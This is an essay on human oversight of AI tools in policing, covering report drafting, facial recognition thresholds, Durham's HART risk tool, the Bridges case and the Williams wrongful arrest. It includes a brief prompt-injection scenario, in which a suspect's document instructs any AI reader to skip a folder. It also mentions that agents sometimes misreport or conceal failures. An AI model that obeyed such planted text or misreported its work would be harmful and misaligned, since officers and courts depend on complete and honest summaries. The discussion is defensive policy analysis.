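American police forces now use this kind of drafting for everyday reports. Axon, which makes body cameras and Tasers, sells a tool called Draft One that drafts a report from the camera's audio. According to TechSpot, officers have to check and approve the draft. The software also leaves bracketed gaps that the officer has to fill in or delete, so she cannot submit the text untouched. She may still skim the rest of the draft.

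In Utah, a drafting tool produced a report in which an officer turned into a frog, because Disney's *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background. A person caught the error before anyone submitted the report, but this is reassuring only about mistakes that are as obvious. If the film had been a crime drama, the same fault might have attributed a plausible threat to a suspect, which a reviewer could more easily miss.

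Audio also leaves out whatever nobody said aloud. If an officer searched a man because she saw him push something into his sleeve, the draft will not mention that unless she adds it. She can add it from memory, but the draft already reads smoothly without it, even though the legality of the search depends on it.

AI assistance is meant to save officers time. Ian Adams and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial, published in 2024, of 755 reports by 85 patrol officers in one medium-sized American department. AI assistance made no significant difference to how long the reports took to write. This is roughly what Relins and Birks' argument would lead us to expect if officers check properly, but the trial doesn't show whether checking was the reason. Officers may have spent the saved time on checking, or typing may never have been the slow part. The software may also have improved in the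 two years since.

If AI drafts are not kept, nobody can find out later how well officers checked them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, reported in July 2025 that the report-writing software Draft One did not keep the original draft, and that this was deliberate, to spare customers extra disclosure work. When a report contained an error, neither a defence lawyer nor a police supervisor could tell whether the software or the officer had introduced it.

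California's Senate Bill 524, in force since 1 January 2026, requires police to state in any report written wholly or partly with AI that they used it, and to name the program. The officer must sign to confirm that she has reviewed the report and that its facts are true. Her agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the final report, along with a record of who used the software and which footage they used. The draft does not count as the officer's statement, which limits how far a lawyer can blame her for words she deleted.

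The signature adds little to what officers already had to do. The saved AI draft is more useful, because comparing it with the final report shows what the officer changed. If an officer submits 200 reports and changes nothing except the bracketed gaps, her supervisor has a good reason to listen to some of the recordings.

In Hertfordshire, the police had to disclose every version of the transcript and statement that ADA produced, so keeping drafts made more work for disclosure officers and prosecutors. Calder and her co-authors say that criminal justice bodies in England and Wales have not yet agreed how to treat such drafts. Some of the time the software saves officers may be offset by extra work for others, in courts that already have a record backlog.

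### The Derbyshire allegations

Every safeguard so far depends on the officer wanting the text to be accurate. In June 2026, Derbyshire Constabulary announced a criminal investigation into alleged perverting of the course of justice, after an officer allegedly used AI "to create evidential material in a number of cases". The force had taken the officer off frontline duties and made no arrests, according to Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026).

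Cedar News' *Angleterre : enquête sur un policier et des preuves par IA* (2026) says that the Crown Prosecution Service has been in contact with defence teams and courts whose cases may be affected. It adds that the Financial Times reported the officer's suspension on 13 October and that the investigation was still open on 22 October. TechRadar's opinion piece *AI misuse in policing is a warning for any organization* still described the misuse as alleged on 12 November.

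The IOPC is separately investigating a senior Derbyshire detective, who may well be a different person. TechSpot reports that the detective allegedly used Copilot between May 2025 and June 2026 to formulate policy decisions, assess and manage risk, and justify decisions in criminal investigations. The detective has received a gross misconduct notice, but the IOPC has made no finding.

If the allegation about justifying decisions is true, a human in the loop cannot prevent the failure it describes. Detectives write down their reasons so that a supervisor or a court can test them. Software can produce plausible reasons for almost any decision, including one that nobody thought about, and the investigation will look well documented to a supervisor who reads them afterwards.

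Derbyshire had approved Copilot in May 2025 for tasks such as drafting reports and summarising information, on condition that officers entered no operational, sensitive or personal data. That condition seems to leave little police information for officers to summarise. The detective allegedly broke the condition. The force identified the matter in an internal review and referred it to the IOPC on 23 June 2026.

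### How wide a pause should be

Relins and Birks want police to pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers have methods for evaluating it in particular police tasks and enough findings to show how it behaves in them. An independent body with legal powers would decide when the evidence was sufficient. Until then, they want forces to prefer narrow tools wherever those can do the job.

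Their best reason for a pause is that a force will find it very hard to act on a study showing that the summaries are unreliable once it has cut its typing staff and promised savings to its funders. A pause on operational use would still allow trials like Hertfordshire's, so the research needed to end the pause could continue.

The proposed pause is broad, though, because Relins and Birks would treat a whole system as general-purpose if a language model performs any step in it. The pause would halt the bicycle search along with the risk summary, even though an officer can check the search at a glance and has to read the file to check the summary. It also wouldn't stop officers who ignore rules, since they can reach a chatbot from any phone. The Derbyshire detective is accused of ignoring restrictions that already existed.

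The argument about repeated work supports a narrower pause, limited to text that replaces material the decision-maker will not read. This would include a summary that a supervisor uses instead of a child protection file. It would not include a report by an officer who attended the incident, provided that the force keeps the recording and the first draft. The pause that forces in England and Wales adopted in June 2026 covered court statements. Errors in these statements do obvious damage, but at least two people who know the facts can read the text.

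### When software takes many steps between checks

An AI agent uses a language model to plan a task and carry it out in several steps, such as searching databases, opening files and sending messages. An officer could ask one to prepare a case file. It might find the earlier reports, transcribe two interviews, summarise them, fill in a risk assessment and draft the report for the prosecutor. The officer would see only the final report, and a mistake in the first search could affect everything in it.

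Small error rates add up over a long task. If each of 20 steps has a 98% chance of being right and the errors are independent, all 20 will be right about 67% of the time. In practice, AI agents sometimes correct their own mistakes, which raises that figure, but an early mistake can also cause later ones.

Asking the officer to approve each step does not solve the problem. An officer handling 30 cases in an eight-hour shift, with 20 steps per case, would have to give 600 approvals, or one every 48 seconds with no time for anything else. Mitchell and her co-authors describe "approval fatigue", in which people who face a stream of such requests stop paying attention to what they approve. They also report that experienced programmers tend to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. Much of this evidence comes from programming, where a bad change is often easy to reverse,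 unlike a message sent to the wrong witness.

An agent's account of its own work cannot replace checking the work itself, because agents sometimes give misleading reports or conceal failures. Mitchell and colleagues also worry that an officer who no longer reads interviews or assembles files will gradually lose the skill she needs to notice when an agent has done these tasks badly. They propose deliberate interruptions at important points, rotation of supervisors, and training to recognise fatigue.

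Interrupting an officer for approval makes most sense just before a step that is hard to undo, such as deleting a record, contacting someone outside the force or adding a document to a case file. If the agent preparing the case file needed approval only to submit the risk assessment and the prosecutor's report, the officer would have 60 approvals in a shift instead of 600, with eight minutes for each. That is enough time to follow the links behind the main claims, but not to read the interviews.

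AI agents used by police would also have to read material that suspects wrote. Calder and her co-authors describe prompt injection, in which someone uses text to override a system's instructions, and warn that it is especially dangerous when the model can send emails or query databases. A suspect could leave a document on his phone containing an instruction for any AI that reads it to skip the folder beside it. If the AI followed it, the final summary would omit the folder, and the officer who approved the summary would see nothing wrong.

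## Oversight when a tool is designed and bought

Before an officer sees an AI output, other people have decided what data the software can use, what it searches for and what confidence threshold a result must meet to be reported. Those choices determine much of what the officer can later see and change. If one of them causes an error that never appears on her screen, she cannot correct it, so someone has to examine the choice itself.

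Some choices can be corrected after a tool is in use. The Metropolitan Police raised its facial recognition threshold twice in 2024 and could presumably change it again quickly. A force cannot so easily retrain software it does not own or rewrite a five-year contract. Early oversight matters most for choices that are hard to undo and for choices whose effects nobody will notice once the tool is running.

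### What a threshold settles in advance

Suppose cameras scan 50,000 people in a day, and the police are looking for 20 of them. The force can run the same software at either of two thresholds.

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sought people who trigger an alert | 18 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Other people who trigger a false alert | About 50 (1 in 1,000) | About 5 (1 in 10,000) |
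| Total alerts | 68 | 21 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 26% | 76% |

The stricter threshold spares about 45 people a false alert but misses two more people on the watchlist. Whether that is worthwhile depends on who is on the list. It probably is for shoplifters, but if the list contains only people wanted for murder, the force might accept the 45 extra false alerts to find two more of them. The officer at the screen is badly placed to judge, because she sees the false alerts but not the people the software missed.

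She can't make up for a badly chosen threshold either. If she wrongly accepts a quarter of the false alerts, as the volunteers in the Maryland face-matching experiment did, about 12 people face an unjustified stop at the looser threshold and about one at the stricter. Even without review, the stricter threshold would lead to only five unjustified stops. To match that at the looser threshold, she would have to reject nine in ten false alerts.

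Developers may choose the threshold for reasons that have little to do with policing. *Principles for Responsible AI Innovation*, a guide from INTERPOL and the United Nations crime research institute UNICRI, explains that developers set it to get the most right answers overall. That is a poor goal here, because software that never raised an alert would score higher than software at the looser threshold. It would be wrong about only the 20 sought people, making it 99.96% accurate, while software at the looser threshold is wrong about 52 people and is 99.90% accurate.

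The watchlist matters as much as the threshold. If the police were looking for 200 of the 50,000 people, the looser threshold would still detect 90% of them, or 180 people, and 78% of its alerts would be right. With the same software, an officer could then reasonably trust an alert that she should have doubted when the list was shorter.

### How Durham weighed two kinds of error

Durham Constabulary, a force in north-east England, began using the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) in mid-2016, according to the University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence*. HART forecast whether someone under arrest would commit a serious offence in the next two years (high risk), only a less serious one (moderate risk) or none (low risk). Its designers used data from about 104,000 custody events between 2008 and 2012 to build a random forest, a model that uses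 the most common prediction from many decision trees.

*Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers* (Urwin, 2016) tests the tool and explains that a random forest can use cost ratios "decided by the organisation" to treat some errors as worse than others. Durham most wanted to avoid a low forecast for someone who then committed a serious offence.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how such a ratio can change who is labelled high risk. Suppose a man has a 20% chance of committing a serious offence, and the designers count missing a serious offender as ten times as bad as wrongly labelling someone high risk. Leaving him out of the high-risk group has an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2. Putting him in has an expected loss of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the software labels him high risk. With a ratio of three to one, the expected loss from leaving him out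 would be only 0.6, and the software would not label him high risk. In general, with a ratio of *r* to one, the software labels someone high risk when their probability of committing a serious offence exceeds 1/(1 + *r*), which is about 9% at ten to one and 25% at three to one.

Urwin tested HART on 14,882 custody events from 2013 that the designers had not used to build it. The rate of the worst error was 2%, but keeping it low meant making the tool more likely to forecast serious harm. Oswald, Grace and colleagues (2018) report in *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* that overall accuracy in the 2013 data was 62.8%, and that HART gave the right forecast for 52.7% of the people who turned out to be high risk. The other 47.3% received a moderate or low forecast, which a custody officer who had heard only about the 2% might not guess.

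A moderate forecast made a suspect eligible for Checkpoint, a programme that offered an alternative to prosecution, so the cost ratios helped determine who was eligible. Officers kept their discretion, and in early results their own forecasts agreed with HART's only 55.5% of the time. But an officer's disagreement with one forecast did not change the ratios, which applied to everyone who later came through custody.

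Durham's caution may have been justified. The journalist Thompson (2022) reports in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* that HART predicted reoffending slightly better overall than custody sergeants did in a two-year pilot. The force also chose its weighting deliberately and tested the result on fresh data. A force that buys finished software may never learn that someone chose a weighting.

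### Green's case against relying on the reviewer

Ben Green's survey of 41 policies leads to a more general argument for starting early. Besides the 20 that restrict "solely" automated decisions, Green counts 14 that stress human discretion and seven that require "meaningful" human input. By human oversight he means a person's judgement about a particular output, so his criticism is of decision support and not of supervision across the lifecycle. The argument runs roughly as follows:

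1. These policies let an agency use a risky algorithm on condition that a person oversees its outputs.
2. Most research suggests that people cannot do this reliably.
3. So the condition does not remove the risk that made it necessary.
4. The condition still reassures the public, and it moves the blame from the people who chose the tool to the people who operate it.
5. So an agency should have to justify the tool, and prove that the proposed oversight works, before adopting it.

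Green's example for the third step is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 the court let judges consult the scores when sentencing, provided they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have passed the same one without the score. Green replies that if a score may never change a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it may, the court has to decide whether the score is good enough.

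He illustrates the fourth step with a wrongful arrest in Detroit after a false face match. The technology companies blamed the officers who had used the software. The police chief also blamed them, attributing the failure to "a horrible investigation". Yet the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and his department's leaders had chosen to use it.

The second premise is a little too strong. Green cites a study in which staff using a child welfare tool in Pennsylvania overrode many of its errors, and people in the face-matching experiments usually did better with software than without it. But his conclusion depends only on the weaker claim that nobody can assume a review works without testing it. The fourth premise rests on examples. Nobody has counted how many bad tools agencies would have rejected if they couldn't promise a human check, and Detroit might have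 bought its system anyway.

Some of what Green asks for would still be needed if reviewers made no mistakes. Even if officers caught every false match, a city could object to the police tracking people at lawful protests, and better matching would make that tracking more effective. That objection is about whether to have the system, which officers reviewing alerts can't decide.

### Why the human check failed in *Bridges*

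English law already imposes a narrower duty of roughly the kind Green wants. Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. In *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020), Edward Bridges argued before the Court of Appeal that South Wales Police had never found out whether its facial recognition software made more mistakes about women or people from ethnic minorities.

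The lower court had rejected this argument, partly because of what the judges called a "human failsafe". At least two people, including a police officer, had to decide to act on the match before officers could stop anyone.

The Court of Appeal held that the failsafe did not discharge the duty. The duty concerns the process a public body follows before and while it adopts a policy, but the failsafe affected what happened to each match afterwards. People also misidentify faces, which is why judges in criminal trials warn juries about identification evidence. The failsafe also did not address Bridges's complaint that the force had no information about possible bias in the software. An officer who compares one pair of photographs at a time could correctly dismiss every false alert and never learn that most of them concerned women.

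The force also relied on a police constable's review of 290 alerts from 2017 and 2018. Only 82 (28%) were correct, close to the figure for the looser threshold in the example above. Of the alerts about women, 82% were false, compared with 66% of those about men. The constable saw no bias in this, partly because many of the false alerts about women involved two people on the watchlist with unusually generic faces.

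His figures were not enough to settle the matter. The system deleted unmatched data almost immediately, so nobody knew how many men and women had walked past. There were 124 false alerts about men and 84 about women. If the crowds were half female, men were more likely to trigger a false alert. If 30,000 men and 10,000 women had passed, women were about twice as likely to trigger one. A force that wants to delete this data and still know the error rates has to test the software separately, on faces whose sex and ethnicity it knows.

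The supplier would not release details of its training data, which it considered commercially sensitive. The court found this understandable but said it did not relieve the force of its duty, which a public body cannot delegate. The deployments were a trial, but the judges thought that, if anything, this made it "all the more important" to gather the information before or during the trial.

*Proving algorithmic discrimination* (Maxwell and Tomlinson, 2020) interprets the case as a ruling on whether the government or the person affected must test a government algorithm. This matters in practice because Bridges could not have tested the software himself. His expert witness, a professor of computer science, could not say whether the software was biased without access to the data behind it.

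The duty requires only reasonable steps, and the court did not find that the software was biased. Once a force has properly considered the likely effects, it decides how much weight to give them. A force could therefore test its software, find that it makes somewhat more mistakes about women, and go ahead without breaching this duty. Other parts of the Equality Act, which prohibit discrimination itself, might still stop it.

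### Spread-out blame, weak committees and small forces

Moving oversight earlier brings in many more people. The College of Policing's *Suggested roles and responsibilities* (2025) lists about 15 roles and teams, from the chief constable to the human resources department. If the tool later harms someone, the analyst can say that the tests were sound for the purpose she was given, the procurement team that it bought what the specification described, and the project lead that he had already handed the tool over. With so many people involved, there is a risk that nobody takes the blame, whereas Elish worried that the operator would take all of it.

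The College holds the chief constable accountable, which is necessary but not quite enough, since a chief constable cannot know why somebody chose a particular cost ratio in 2016. *Guidance for Implementing AI Accountability in Policing* (2025), published by the security research centre CENTRIC as part of the AIPAS project, asks forces to record who is responsible for designing, buying, operating, modifying and withdrawing a tool. If the record also gives reasons, someone can still question a choice after the person who made it has left.

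Early oversight can also turn into paperwork. CENTRIC tells forces to go beyond "minimum compliance checklists", though much of its own guidance is lists. With a list, someone has to ask whether the software is biased, but the list does not stop the force from buying biased software.

The data ethics committee in the West Midlands advises on projects from the police force's data laboratory. It has met at least quarterly since 2019 and publishes its papers and minutes, but it has no budget or powers of its own. *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024) draws on the committee's documents and 26 interviews. It concludes that such a committee can improve police AI, but only if it has a clear function, proper support and the visible backing of the chief constable and the police and crime commissioner. The committee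 also depends on somebody bringing it a project, and a member of staff who uses Copilot for a web search, as allegedly happened at the same force in 2025, has no obvious reason to consult it.

Cost is the hardest objection to answer. Durham stopped using HART in 2021 because of "the resources required to constantly refine and refresh the model" and meet legal and ethical standards, according to *FOI reveals over 12000 people profiled by flawed Durham police*, by the criminal justice campaign group Fair Trials. If Durham could not keep this up, even with Cambridge researchers and outside funding for the original work, other small forces will struggle too.

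Forces can share some of the work of testing a tool. The College of Policing's *Scoping, risk and commissioning* (2025) advises them to build on what others have tested and to ask national bodies what already exists. Forces that use the same face-matching software do not each need to measure its basic error rates, but each needs to check its own cameras, watchlists and officers. A force that lacks the resources for even these local checks should not buy the tool, and in that sense Durham's decision to stop was good oversight.

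### Deciding whether to use AI, and for what

Police forces can reject a tool most cheaply before they buy it. The College of Policing tells forces to start by stating the problem, with evidence, and accepts that AI may be the wrong solution. CENTRIC asks them to show why AI would do better than conventional methods. INTERPOL and UNICRI warn that agencies may feel pressure to adopt AI when the benefit is unclear, and say that they should not buy a system without a clear legal basis for using it.

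The College's list of costs includes some that a supplier's quotation will probably leave out, such as the time of the human in the loop and the extra work that the outputs create. For example, a tool might identify 300 high-risk domestic abuse cases a week for a unit that can visit 100 families. It would help the unit choose which 100 to visit, which could be worthwhile, but it would not protect the other 200. If the business case assumed that faster scoring would protect more families, the force would do better to spend the money on staff.

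Some researchers would ban certain police uses of AI. Green wants "red lines" against uses such as facial recognition, which he thinks no human check can make acceptable. Oswald and colleagues, in their paper on HART, argue for excluding algorithms from some decisions that affect the right to life or the fundamentals of a fair trial. A broad reading of that proposal could rule out Spain's VioGén, but officers would still have to ration protection without its scores. CENTRIC makes a related point by asking forces to list the risks of not using AI alongside the risks of using it. The case for a ban is stronger where the police don't need to make the decision at all.

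A force that goes ahead has to define the task narrowly enough for someone to test it. "Improve public safety" is too vague to test. "Alert officers at this station to people wanted for violent offences" specifies who is on the list and what an alert is for, so a tester can count the mistakes. A narrow definition also makes it easier to notice when the use expands. CENTRIC gives the example of facial recognition that a force introduces for serious crime and later uses on peaceful protesters.

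The definition should state what relevant information the software will lack. HART used only Durham's own records, not those of other forces or the national police databases. This gave custody officers a specific reason to overrule it, because they might know of a conviction in Newcastle that it could not count. Instructing officers to look for such information is far more useful than giving them a general reminder to use their judgement.

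### Testing the software and the reviewer together

Suppliers can test software by itself, but that does not show how well officers will use it. Green therefore wants agencies to run experiments on how well people and the software work together before adopting it. The first experiments would use members of the public, which is quick and inexpensive, and later ones would use the staff who would work with the software. None of the policies he surveyed required this at the time.

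Officers using the first version of HART had to record their own forecast each time, which let researchers compare officers' forecasts with the tool's. The comparison shows whether officers or HART predict better, but not whether seeing HART's forecast helps officers make better decisions.

A test of live facial recognition would need to compare three approaches: acting on every alert, having officers review alerts before acting, and using the force's present method, such as carrying photographs of wanted people. The force has no reason to buy the software if reviewed alerts are no better than the present method, and no reason to rely on the review if it doesn't reduce the errors that matter most.

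The test also has to include false alerts at about the rate officers will see on the job, because people miss more mismatches when mismatches are rare. Officers who are tested on a set in which half the alerts are false will look better than they are. A test with 100 false alerts would measure the share that officers catch to within about ten percentage points either way. At the stricter threshold in the example, where about 24% of alerts are false, that test needs roughly 420 alerts. At London's 2024 rate of 2.1%, it needs nearly 4,800. Reviewing 4,800 alerts at one minute each would take 80 hours, or half a day for each of 20 officers, which is little time for a system that will scan hundreds of thousands of faces.

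Experts disagree about where a force can run such a test. Oswald and colleagues, in their paper on HART, would permit controlled, time-limited use of unproven algorithms in live policing. INTERPOL and UNICRI hold that a force has no legitimate goal when it intrudes on people's privacy purely to try out a system in the field. A force can avoid much of this disagreement by starting with volunteers and old cases, where a mistake harms nobody. Only live use can answer some questions, such as how officers behave at the end of a cold shift.

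Officers can contribute before there is a tool to test. Nowack and colleagues drew 827 requirements from their interviews with investigators, who said that existing tools produced many false positives. One investigator preferred a slower system if it was more accurate. A supplier who assumed that the police mainly wanted speed would have built the wrong tool, and reviewing individual outputs would not have fixed that.

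### Building in override and the right to test

INTERPOL and UNICRI want human control during a system's development as well as its use, and they advise police forces to check that developers have built in the functions this control requires. CENTRIC asks whether staff can override an output, stop the system, and fully reverse a wrong result. A tool can allow one of these actions but not the others. For example, an officer may be able to reject a single face match but have no way to stop the cameras, and stopping them would not free someone already detained because of a wrong match.

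An override button does not make up for a poor tool. Green points out that if an agency expects its staff to overrule the software constantly, it should improve the software or stop using it. Designers also decide how much effort an override takes. Catalonia's RisCanvi, for example, requires a second approval for each one.

The contract determines what a force can do about faults it discovers later. The College of Policing describes three ways to obtain a tool. A force that buys one off the shelf needs the least expertise, but has the least scope to adapt the tool or reduce bias in it. Building one with a supplier gives the force more control but may take more time and money. A force that builds its own tool can explain and fix it most easily, if the force has the skills.

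Because forces buy so many of their tools, the contract is often their main protection. CENTRIC's list of what a contract should cover includes audit and inspection, monitoring and updates, documentation, access, and termination. A force has most influence over these terms before it signs, because afterwards the company may have little reason to agree to anything the contract does not require.

The right to run tests is probably more useful than the right to see the training data. In *Bridges*, the expert wanted to know which faces the supplier had used, and the supplier replied that it had used roughly equal numbers of men and women. Neither fact would show how often the software is wrong about women in Cardiff. A force can measure this error rate without seeing inside the software if the contract lets the force, or an independent laboratory, run a large set of known faces through the system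 and publish the results. The contract should allow the same test after every update.

### Ethics review before the decision

The College of Policing's *Governance* (2025) tells forces not to deploy AI without some form of ethical scrutiny. For high-risk tools, it strongly encourages a committee with an independent chair, which the police and crime commissioner's office convenes and runs. Members should include academics from relevant fields, people with policing backgrounds and, as far as possible, people who reflect the area's communities. Lower-risk tools can go to a less formal group, as long as it is separate from the project's board.

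Green would go further and give the public, or an elected body, the power to refuse a tool. He cites an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology. Before deciding, the council publishes the department's report and discusses it at an open meeting. In England and Wales the chief constable can reject a committee's advice, but the College asks forces to record the advice, its effect on the final decision and any trade-offs, and to publish documents where appropriate.

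Such a record gives an advisory committee some leverage, because a chief constable who ignores a warning will have to explain why if it proves right. This works best if the committee sees the choice the force is making. Members can do little with a paper saying that the software is 99.9% accurate, but if they see that one setting finds two more wanted people a day and wrongly flags 45 more passers-by, they can ask who those two people are likely to be.

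## Oversight when officers act on an output

An officer still has to decide what to do about a man whose face the software has matched, no matter how carefully her force chose that software. Her decision depends on her care, but also on her rank, her training, the time she has and what her superiors will say if she disagrees with the match.

### Four conditions for a useful check

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. The paper concludes that a person's oversight is effective if and only if it meets four conditions.

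| Condition | Meaning | What it takes in a police force |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can change the outcome | Authority to reject a match, call off a stop or release someone |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the risk and how to reduce it | Training, the original images or file, the tool's error rate, and time to look |
| Self-control | She can choose a course of action and carry it out | Reasonable shifts, breaks, and work that holds her attention |
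| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk | No targets that reward acceptance, and protection if she disagrees |

An officer can meet three of these conditions and still fail as a check. For instance, her sergeant may already have ordered the arrest by the time she sees that two photographs show different men. Sterz and colleagues also warn about "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does nothing.

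The knowledge condition is harder to meet than it looks. An officer may have good training, two clear photographs and ten minutes to compare them, and still not notice that they show different men. By this definition she lacks sufficient knowledge, but nobody could tell that from her working conditions. The conditions are therefore more useful for explaining why a check will fail than for showing that one works. Showing that a check works requires a test with known errors.

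Officers who disagree with an output need protection because they risk more by wrongly dismissing it than by wrongly following it. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes American doctors who have to consult a risk score before prescribing certain drugs. The company that produces the score insists that it does not replace a doctor's diagnosis, but a doctor who overrules it risks prosecution for overprescribing. An officer who dismisses an alert faces a similar risk if the man it flagged then stabs someone, whereas an officer who follows an alert and stops an innocent man can blame the software. A force could protect officers who dismiss alerts by promising to judge them on the reasons they recorded at the time, whatever happened later.

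Sterz and colleagues point out that extra paperwork for overrides can also deter officers from making them. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that satisfying work could encourage the right intentions, but its proposals cannot stop someone who intends to do the job badly.

Sterz and colleagues argue that power, knowledge and self-control are also what make a person morally responsible. If they are right, when a police force gives an officer no real choice, the officer's oversight does not work and the force cannot fairly blame the officer. People seem to sense this. In a drone-crash experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash than those who had one.

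### What the officer is there to do

Crootof and colleagues argue that lawmakers who require a human in the loop rarely specify what that person is meant to do. They list nine possible roles, including correcting errors, justifying decisions and taking responsibility.

These roles need different powers. An officer who is supposed to correct errors must be able to change the result. An officer who has to justify a decision to the person it affects must understand how the system reached its output, but need not be able to change it. An officer who is there only to take the blame needs no power at all, and Crootof and colleagues borrow the term "liability sponge" for this role. They think it can be legitimate to hold an officer responsible if she has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision.

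A force that has not chosen between these roles may assign them all to one officer without equipping her for any of them. With live facial recognition, for example, an officer who stops a man will have to explain why. Telling him only that the system flagged him does little to justify the stop, even if the match is correct.

Police principles mostly assume that the human's role is to correct the system's errors, but many errors can remain after human review. Crootof and colleagues report that when Michigan's system for detecting unemployment benefit fraud made accusations by itself, 93% were wrong. Of the accusations that a person reviewed, 44% were still wrong. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others, so review may not explain all of the improvement.

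Human review can also add useful friction by slowing police down. If officers must look at every match, a force can stop only so many people in a day. Faster review would raise that limit, so a city worried about mass surveillance might not want it.

### The arrest of Robert Williams

On 9 January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in his driveway, in front of his wife and two young daughters, for a watch theft he had not committed. The details come from the *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which his lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union and the University of Michigan filed in his lawsuit. The city later settled without admitting liability.

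A man in a baseball cap took five watches from a Shinola shop on 2 October 2018. Five months later, a detective picked a dark, blurry still from the security footage for a facial recognition search. The cap hid part of the man's face. The force had no policy on image quality, and an analyst sent the still to the Michigan State Police.

The state police sent back a report naming Williams. The software had matched the still to his expired driving licence. His current licence photograph was also on file but had not come up as a likely match. The report carried a warning in capital letters that it was not a positive identification. It included no confidence score or other candidates, and the Detroit police asked for neither.

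Another detective took over in May 2019. By then the force required a colleague to review facial recognition matches, but he relied on the earlier match without a review. A salesperson had talked to the thief face to face for about 25 seconds, but the detective tried twice to show photographs to shop staff and failed. He then turned to a security consultant who had only watched the footage and already knew that facial recognition had produced a match. She compared six photographs with a still she had brought and picked Williams. The detective, who knew which photograph showed Williams, stood nearby.

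The detective requested a warrant the same day. He called the match a "hit" and did not mention that the consultant was not an eyewitness. None of his supervisors were in the office, so a sergeant from timekeeping, who had no investigative experience, signed the request. Neither the prosecutor who approved it nor the magistrate who issued the warrant had received the video.

Nobody checked where Williams had been during the theft. He had been driving home from work outside Detroit. The day after the arrest, two investigators showed him the still. He held it next to his face, and they realised he was not the man in it. They told him they had no authority to release him, and he spent about eight more hours in custody, roughly 30 in total.

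The prosecutor and the magistrate had the power to prevent the arrest but lacked the facts. The sergeant could have refused to sign but lacked the training to know he should. The investigators who recognised the mistake could not act on it. Only the detective had both the power and most of the facts. He may not have understood how weak a match was as evidence, since the complaint alleges that he had no training as a detective or in facial recognition. It also alleges that his omissions were deliberate or reckless, which would be a failure of intentions. An extra signature from someone who saw the same paperwork would probably not have helped.

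*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns against scapegoating the person in the loop for failures outside that person's control. This only partly defends the detective. The force had failed to train him, but he did not need training to tell a magistrate that his witness had not seen the crime.

Ten months passed between the match and the day the police came to his house, so lack of time does not explain the arrest either. In September 2019 the force had banned facial recognition for non-violent thefts, but it did not apply the rule to searches it had already made. A force that tightens its rules should also review earlier leads it has not yet acted on.

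### Independent evidence and photo line-ups

The settlement is attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024), and the court can enforce it until June 2028. Detroit also paid Williams $300,000, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*. Several of the rules correspond closely to what went wrong:

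- Police may search only with still images, and only for serious violent crimes and the worst home burglaries. An examiner must reject an unsuitable image.
- The report on a match must describe the image's defects and any editing. It must also give the number and dates of other photographs of the same person in the database, which would have revealed Williams's newer licence.
- Police may not hold a photo line-up on the strength of a match alone, and only someone who saw the suspect in person may take part.
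- An officer who does not know which person is the suspect must show the photographs one at a time, without mentioning facial recognition.
- A match and a line-up together are never enough for an arrest or a warrant request. Police need further independent and reliable evidence.
- Two commanders must approve in writing before the police make an arrest or request a warrant.

The limit on which crimes police can investigate with facial recognition would have spared Williams, but it would not help everyone. Detroit's police chief announced new rules in August 2023 after a woman who was eight months pregnant said police had wrongly charged her with carjacking. Police can still use facial recognition in carjacking cases, so someone in her position depends on the rules about evidence.

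Those rules treat a line-up after a face match as weak evidence, even if the witness saw the crime. The ACLU (2024) explains that such a line-up is essentially rigged, because a computer has already selected the suspect for looking like the criminal.

A detective who counts a facial recognition match and a line-up identification as two separate pieces of evidence is largely counting the same resemblance twice. As an invented example, suppose there is a 20% chance that a suspect is the robber, and that a witness would pick him out of a line-up 60% of the time if he were guilty. If the police suspected him because his car was nearby, the witness might pick him 5% of the time if he were innocent. Being picked would then multiply the odds of guilt by 12 and raise the chance from 20% to 75%. But if the software found him by his face, the witness might pick him 40% of the time even if he were innocent.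 Being picked would then multiply the odds by only 1.5 and raise the chance to about 27%.

An officer can test whether evidence is independent of the match by asking whether it would look much the same if the software had found an innocent lookalike. A colleague's opinion of the photographs would look much the same, as would the consultant's, so neither is independent. Phone location data, fingerprints or a work rota would probably look different. The police may look for such evidence because of the match, as long as it could show that the match was wrong.

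Under this rule, Detroit police may be unable to arrest a man who robs a stranger in an empty street and leaves no other trace, even if the software and the victim both identify him. That is the right result given the 27% figure, but some victims will see a guilty man go free.

Independent evidence also protects people after an arrest. Phil Mayor, one of Williams's lawyers, told ABC News that people charged on the basis of a face match and a line-up often face heavy pressure to plead guilty. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) reports that the settlement requires police and prosecutors to tell defence lawyers when they have used facial recognition as evidence. A lawyer who knows this can advise a client to fight a weak case.

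### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, armed police went to Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, because of a false alert that reviewers had rejected. Omnilert, software that searches school camera footage for guns, had flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who was sitting outside the school with a bag of crisps.

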